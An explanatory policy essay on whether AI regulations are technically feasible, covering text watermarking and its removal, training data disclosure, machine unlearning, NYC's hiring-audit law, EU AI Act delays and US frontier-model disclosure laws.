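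Having another AI paraphrase the text is easier still. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), paraphrasing erased every mark that the detector had found in text watermarked with KGW and another scheme, Unigram. With SynthID, it erased 58 of 59. The SynthID result should be treated with some caution because the researchers used a version from a research toolkit, which detected only 20 percent of the marked texts before the attack. Google's own system may do better. The paper also cites an earlier test in which SynthID detected about 50 percent of texts after paraphrasing and 23 percent after translation.

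Better engineering can raise these figures, but *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that it cannot produce a "strong" watermark, one that no attacker with limited computing power can erase without clearly lowering the quality of the text. The proof assumes that the attacker has two tools. One checks whether a text is still a good answer to the prompt. The other makes small random changes that have a reasonable chance of keeping the answer good and, when repeated, can turn any good answer into almost any other.

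The attacker makes a change, keeps it if the quality holds up, and repeats this many times. The text ends up close to a random selection from all the good answers. A usable detector cannot flag most good answers, because it would then flag human writing too, so it will probably miss this one. The attacker needs neither the watermark key nor the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues used this attack to remove the watermarks of three text watermarking schemes with only minor loss of quality. They expect the attack's assumptions to become easier to meet as AI gets better at judging and rewriting text.

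The theorem means developers could not comply with a law that requires an unremovable mark. A mark can still identify much of the text that people paste from a chatbot into a web page without trying to hide its source.

Making a watermark harder to remove can also make it easier to abuse. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes schemes that watermark the meaning of sentences, which survive paraphrasing but take more computation. It also reports that robust watermarks are inherently open to forgery. If a watermark survives heavy editing, somebody can add a libel to a watermarked text and the detector will still attribute the whole text to the AI company. A regulator can reasonably treat a detected watermark as a lead, but a court should want more evidence before relying on it.

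### What the EU and India require

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect. The methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The duty began on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, which the law firm Reed Smith calls the AI Omnibus, gave providers until 2 December to comply for systems already on the market. Providers can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for a breach, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

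*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, concluded that no single method meets all the Act's requirements for text. The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) accepts this conclusion. It normally requires companies to combine signed metadata with a watermark, but allows a watermark alone for plain text. Companies must also offer a free detector, though they may restrict the text detector to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because its results could mislead the public.

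The code says marks should withstand ordinary edits, including paraphrasing, translation and word substitution, again as far as technically feasible. It sets no maximum error rate, and companies may test against their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. A regulator therefore has no figure to judge OpenAI's 17 percent against. The vague standard made it possible to introduce the duty in 2026, but it also makes the duty hard to enforce against a company that uses a weak watermark.

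Companies have carried out the duty in different ways. OpenAI marks eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex only in the EU, and lets business customers elsewhere opt in, according to *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. It has also added watermarking to many older models, but Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that some of them may not mark text reliably when a customer changes the settings that control how the model picks words.

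By 18 November 2026 the code had 266 signatories, according to the European Commission. They included Meta, which had refused to sign the EU's separate code for general-purpose models a year earlier (Euronews, 2025). The published list does not include xAI or the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI. Companies that offer their systems in the EU must follow the law even if they haven't signed the code, but anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave out the watermarking step. Puccetti suggests building the watermark into the weights of such models, though users can alter the weights too.

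Each company also has its own key, so a negative result from Anthropic's detector does not show whether ChatGPT wrote a text. Under the code, companies have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. Even then, a text without a watermark could have been written by a person, by a model that never added one, or by a model whose watermark somebody removed. Identifying all AI content would require software that recognises AI text without a watermark, and the code's drafters did not consider such software mature enough to meet the Act's requirements.

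India's labelling rules, in force since 20 February 2026, cover realistic AI-generated images, audio and video but leave out text, which is the hardest to label. A draft from October 2025 would have required the label to cover at least 10 percent of an image, but the final version requires only that the label be prominent. Large social media platforms must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use technical measures to check the answer. Checking uploads is harder than marking output, because a platform receives content from every generator, including those that add no mark.

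Given the objection to labelling, a government can still make identifiable companies mark most of what they generate, but it cannot promise the public that unmarked content was made by people.

### Disclosing training data

A developer has to collect its training data before using it, so it should be able to say where the data came from. Giving a detailed account is harder, because a large web crawl contains billions of pages and no complete register shows who owns the copyright in each.

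The European Commission's 2025 template for public summaries of training data covers sources rather than individual works. Providers of general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, must name the main public datasets they used, say whether they used licensed data, user data or AI-generated data, and describe how they respected copyright owners' requests to opt out. For data taken from websites, they must list the top 10 percent of internet domains by the amount of content collected. Smaller companies can list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is less. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025.

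A program can produce this list of domains from the crawl's records. The Swiss universities that built Apertus, an open model released in September 2025, published a summary for the EU alongside it. They had deliberately used openly available data, so disclosure was easier for them than for a company with secret sources. The summary would help a newspaper whose site is among the largest sources, but an author with a small website may not find it on the list. A novelist cannot use a list of domains to tell whether a particular book was in the data.

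California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires less. Developers must post a "high-level summary" that covers, among other things, the sources or owners of their datasets, whether the datasets contain copyrighted or personal material, and roughly how many data points they contain. A company can truthfully answer that its data includes copyrighted works without naming any. Anthropic, for example, has described its training data as a mixture of public web pages, data from other companies, contractors and consenting users, and synthetic data. A publisher cannot learn from this description whether the data includes its archive.

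xAI sued to block the California law in December 2025, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The company's argument is about the value of secrecy, and it presupposes that xAI has the information. Before either law was being enforced, the 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project led from Stanford, gave companies an average of about 40 points out of 100 and found training data to be one of the subjects on which they disclosed least.

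The objection to disclosure is mainly that it would burden developers, and much of that burden is having to reveal information they keep secret. The objection is stronger against a rule that requires a list of every copyrighted work. Checking whether a summary is complete is also harder than writing one, because an outsider would need the developer's records and some assurance that none were left out.

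### Deleting one person's data

EU data protection law gives people the right to have false personal data corrected and, in some circumstances, to have their data erased. In April 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian authority that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI had replied that it could not correct the date, and could block it only by blocking everything else about him. In March 2025 noyb filed a second complaint, in Norway, because ChatGPT had falsely said that Arve Hjalmar Holmen murdered two of his sons. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story, but noyb objected that the false information might still be inside the model.

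A bank can delete a customer's details because they occupy known rows in a database, but a model doesn't store what it learns separately, since every training example shifts many of the same weights. A model with 70 billion weights that trains on 15 trillion tokens processes more than 200 tokens per weight. It may still be able to repeat passages that appeared many times in its training data, but nobody can identify weights that hold only one man's birthday. In Holmen's case there was probably no record to find, because the model seems to have invented the murders by combining his name with a familiar kind of crime story.

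The surest way to remove a document's influence is to remove it from the data and retrain the model from scratch. Retraining the 405-billion-weight model would cost about $27 million to $38 million, based on Jack Clark's rough estimate of training costs. No company could do that for every request. But developers regularly train new models and can leave the documents out of the next one. A law that lets them wait until then is far cheaper to obey than one that requires deletion within a month. The developer still has to find every document about the person and make sure that the new model does not relearn the information from text the old one wrote.

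"Approximate unlearning" adjusts a model's existing weights, to avoid retraining, until the model does badly on the chosen material. *MUSE*, a 2024 benchmark, tested eight such methods on models with 7 billion weights, using news articles and the Harry Potter books. Most of the methods reduced the model's ability to repeat the text or answer questions about it. But with all but one, an outsider could still find strong statistical evidence of whether the text had been in the training data. The methods also often damaged the model's other abilities and worked poorly on a series of deletion requests.

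Some of the apparent forgetting is easy to reverse. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) tested models after storing their weights less precisely, which people routinely do to save memory. With unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's usefulness, models retained an average of 21 percent of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before this step and 83 percent after it. These methods had changed the weights so little that rounding mostly cancelled the changes.

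*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that lawmakers confuse removing information from a model with keeping it out of the model's output. Success at one does not guarantee the other. A model retrained without a woman's medical record could still infer her illness from other documents, or repeat it when a user pastes the record into the conversation. Even if a model never mentions her illness, its weights may still contain the information, and someone with access to them could recover it.

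Output filters serve only the second goal. They are cheap and quick, but crude. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely described him as guilty in a bribery case in which he was the whistleblower. Such a filter also blocks true statements about him and anyone else with his name, and it protects people only where the developer runs the model.

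The objection therefore holds against a rule requiring developers to remove one person's data from a large model promptly, completely and verifiably. A narrower rule can still require them to delete the original records, filter the current model's output and leave the data out of the next model.

### Deleting the whole model

US regulators have ordered companies to delete entire models, which avoids having to find data in the weights. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, settled a case against Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition without proper consent. Everalbum had to delete the facial recognition models and algorithms it had built with the pictures, and the pictures of customers who had closed their accounts. A 2023 settlement required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete images from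 its facial recognition system and the models built from them, and to tell other companies that had received them to do the same.

Deleting a model file is easy, and the threat of a deletion order gives companies a reason to check their data before training. A photo company can manage without one facial recognition tool, but the same order against the developer of a frontier model would destroy computation worth tens of millions of dollars over what might be a tiny part of the data. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates European authorities, said in December 2024 that they too could order the deletion of a model developed with unlawfully processed data, if the measure was proportionate. Such an order works best while the company still holds every copy of the model.

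## What happened when audit and standards rules took effect?

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, relies on employers to come forward, whereas the Federal Trade Commission issued its deletion orders to companies it had already investigated. An employer that uses certain software to screen job applicants, or staff seeking promotion, must have an independent auditor check the software for bias every year. It must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the software. New York was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), so its law has the longest record of any such rule.

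### The arithmetic of a bias audit

Under rules adopted by the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023), which enforces the law, an auditor first works out what share of applicants the software selects in each racial group and each sex. The auditor then divides each share by that of the most selected group. The result is called the impact ratio. Suppose 400 men and 400 women apply for jobs, and the software selects 160 of the men (40 percent) and 120 of the women (30 percent). The impact ratio for women is

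0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

If the software scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. A ratio of 0.75 is below the four-fifths warning threshold in the 1978 federal hiring guidelines, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer may keep using the software as long as it publishes the ratio.

This is one of the easiest audits to do. The auditor needs only a record of who applied, which groups they belong to and how the software treated them, and doesn't have to understand the software or see its code.

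### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University search for the audits as a job seeker might. They spent up to half an hour on each of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in New York at the time, only 14 had posted an audit. The sample consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

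Wright and colleagues did not conclude that the other 373 employers had broken the law, because the law covers only software that "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Software meets the city's definition only if an employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its use of the software meets the definition, and the law offers no formal way to challenge that decision. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them.

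Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such software, considers itself exempt or is breaking the law. Nobody can calculate the compliance rate, because the number of employers that have to comply is unknown.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audit results. The fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A published ratio of 0.75 could help rejected applicants win a discrimination case that would cost the employer much more. Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8, though nobody outside the company knows why.

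The audits that employers publish may be the ones with favorable results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for the companion study thought that many, perhaps most, tools on the market would have ratios below 0.8.

### Weak data behind the ratios

A larger study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), found problems with the audits themselves. The researchers collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Two of them, including Gerchick, work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination, but the team published its data and code so others can check the results. They found audits for only about 2 percent of the 500 largest American companies. Of the 116 audits, 53 percent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier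 finding of nine in 386, since a single audit can report dozens of ratios.

In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Missing data can change the impact ratio substantially. Suppose that in the example above, another 100 people applied without stating their sex. If all were women whom the software rejected, it selected 120 of 500 women, or 24 percent, and the impact ratio is 0.60. If all were women whom it selected, the rate for women is 44 percent, higher than the rate for men.

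Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation wherever an audit gave the necessary figures. They found that 70 percent of the true ratios could have been below 0.8 in the extreme case where all the missing applicants came from one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28 percent.

Other faults were easier to avoid. The law allows auditors to use "test data" when an employer has too few real records, and about a sixth of the reports did so. In some of these, the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random, so the results don't measure how the software treats people. More than half of the audits included a ratio above 1. The city's definition rules that out, but auditors disagreed about which group to compare the others with.

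Measurement went wrong, but mostly in ways that better rules could correct. The city could ban invented scores and make auditors publish a range when data is missing. It could not make every applicant state their race, so some uncertainty would remain. Few employers posted an audit at all. The measurement problems don't explain that, and a much more likely reason is that the definition lets employers exempt themselves.

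### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a report in December 2025 on the first two years of New York City's AI hiring law. The city department that enforces the law had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 possible violations. They also called the city's hotline to complain about hiring software, and 75 percent of their calls never reached the department.

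One of the test callers was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Timko and Schmidt report this in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, on the website of the consulting firm DCI. DCI sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but its account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main figures.

The department took the 32 companies it reviewed from academics' and campaigners' lists of employers with published audits. The review could therefore reveal badly done audits, but not employers that had failed to post a required one. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to look for violators without a complaint. The Comptroller concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it.

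Lack of expertise was part of the problem. The department's commissioner told the city council in June 2025 that her agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the task (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). But the Comptroller found that when the department judged possible violations, it had neither followed its written procedure for these reviews nor consulted the city's technology office, as it could have.

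Mayuga also testified that the department had received few complaints. That is weak evidence of compliance, because most test calls were misrouted and applicants often can't tell that software rejected them. In its reply to the Comptroller, the department denied that non-compliance was widespread. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a way to find violators without relying on complaints.

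Enforcement may now become stricter. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a larger budget and more staff, and algorithmic decisions are among his early priorities. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them.

Even with more investigators, the definition would remain a problem. An employer can escape it by giving an interview slightly more weight than the software's score, and an investigator would struggle to prove that the employer had not done so. A law could instead cover any software that scores or ranks applicants, which is easier to establish. It could also require every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no such software, so that a missing document would itself be a breach. Gerchick and colleagues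 recommend a similar measure, a public website where the enforcement agency would keep all the audits.

### Standards that came late

The EU's AI Act also regulates hiring software, which it classes as a "high-risk" use. As in New York, a company can decide that its system is exempt, for example because it performs only a narrow clerical task. But the company has to write down its reasons and show them to the authorities on request, and it can't claim the exemption for software that profiles individuals. Investigators would therefore have a written record to examine, which New York's investigators often lack.

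Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, arrange for human oversight and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Companies were supposed to work out what "appropriate" means for their product by using harmonised standards, which are detailed technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has formally listed a standard, the authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal duties it covers. A company may ignore the standard, but must then show in some other way that it complies with the law.

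In May 2023 the Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the AI standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. They had begun work before legislators agreed on the final text of the Act. Their committees seek consensus among delegations from many countries and depend largely on experts whose employers lend their time. The subject was also new to them. A conventional product standard might specify how much force a machine guard must withstand, but the AI standards also had to cover risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, for which engineers had fewer established tests.

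The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them as part of a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to several digital laws. Under the proposal, the duties would begin some months after the standards were ready, or by a final deadline if they were not. Parliament approved the changes to the AI Act in June 2026, and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, gave final approval later that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

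The new law sets fixed dates for the high-risk duties to begin. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, the duties for hiring, credit scoring and the other listed uses now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned. The remaining high-risk duties, for AI built into products such as machinery, begin in August 2028. Mills notes that the law left the main duties for the listed uses unchanged.

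One reading is that the duties were not ready to apply. The Commission gave the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons for the delay. Without standards, each company would have had to guess what level of accuracy a regulator would accept, and some countries would have had no regulator to ask. Large companies can pay lawyers and engineers to make a good guess, but small ones would have struggled much more.

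The other reading is that legislators delayed for political reasons. The European Parliament's press release on the vote, *AI Act* (2026), presents the changes as help for companies that have to comply. Philip Haynes, in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, links them to a debate about balancing innovation and competitiveness with protection of the public. The package also simplified some duties for smaller organisations, which late standards alone would not explain. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes "more cosmetic than real", and says Brussels "only bought (itself) more time".

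The Act itself offers some support for the political reading. Companies may comply without harmonised standards, and the Commission can write substitute specifications if the standards bodies fail to deliver. Legislators also let the duty to mark AI-generated content begin in August 2026 without agreed tests, and they could have done the same with the high-risk duties. But the high-risk duties affect many more kinds of company, so applying them without agreed tests would probably have caused more confusion.

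Both readings are partly right, since the missing standards were a real problem and legislators had other ways to deal with it. In either case, the delay does not show that the duties are technically infeasible, because no company has yet had to meet them.

### From assurance to disclosure

American states have moved away from asking developers of frontier models to judge whether a model is safe enough to release. California's SB 1047 would have asked for that judgment, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 after the legislature passed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish information and report incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar after amendments.

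| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | RAISE Act (begins January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish | Write, follow and publish | Write, follow and publish |
| Releasing a model | Forbidden if it poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed, with a published report | Allowed, with a published report |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required | Not required |
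| Ability to shut down | Required for copies the developer controls | Not required | Not required |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |

SB 1047 defined "critical harm" as events such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. Early versions of the bill required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause or enable such harm. Under the bill's definition, reasonable assurance did not mean full certainty, so the requirement was less strict than critics suggested when they objected that no developer can guarantee this about a general-purpose model.

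The legislature later replaced the phrase with "reasonable care". American courts already apply that standard to drivers and doctors, who can meet it and still cause harm. The objection that the bill required the impossible was therefore much weaker against the final version. Developers could still complain that they did not know what a court would consider reasonable, because the industry had few settled practices to compare theirs with.

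Newsom's main objection was that the bill selected models by their size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He warned that this could give the public a false sense of security. Part of this criticism also applies to SB 53, which selects models by their training compute. But SB 53 requires much less of companies, so a badly chosen threshold does less harm to those it covers.

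Senator Scott Wiener announced the disclosure duties in July 2025 in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. He had also sponsored SB 1047, and he based the new duties on recommendations from experts Newsom convened after vetoing that bill. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that the technology industry lobbied to weaken the law, which lost safety and liability provisions before it passed. Because of this lobbying, it is hard to treat the loss of those provisions as proof that stricter duties were unworkable.

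Disclosure duties are easier to check. An official can find out in minutes whether a company has published a safety plan. Finding out whether the company follows the plan takes access to its records and staff, which frontier developers have so far given outside assessors voluntarily. A company can also make its plan easy to follow by writing it vaguely. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), says that under SB 53 California trusts companies to design their own safety practices, while government bodies verify what the companies say. The report adds that California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the plans should be.

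Self-exemption is less of a problem here than under New York's hiring law. Only a few companies train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, and most are well known, so a missing safety plan would be easy to notice. If a company reports no incidents, however, the state may be unable to tell whether none occurred, the company judged one not serious enough to report, or the company hid one.

California has not yet published useful figures. Its Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, must produce anonymised annual summaries from 2027. Singer and colleagues call the law a "critical first step", but want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and to improve its ability to evaluate models. Several contributors have since joined organisations affected by the law, including Anthropic and the Office of Emergency Services.

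New York's law has no compliance record because its requirements have not yet taken effect. The state's attorney general, who can sue companies that violate the law, set up an AI enforcement unit in November 2026, according to Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety plans and incident reporting.

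Congress could suspend some of these duties before anyone learns how well they work. A bipartisan draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would override for three years state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody had formally introduced it as of December 2026. That month, California's legislators opened their new session with bills that go further than SB 53, including proposals for independent oversight of frontier developers. Newsweek notes that the federal draft could conflict with some of the California bills' requirements for testing and controlling AI development.
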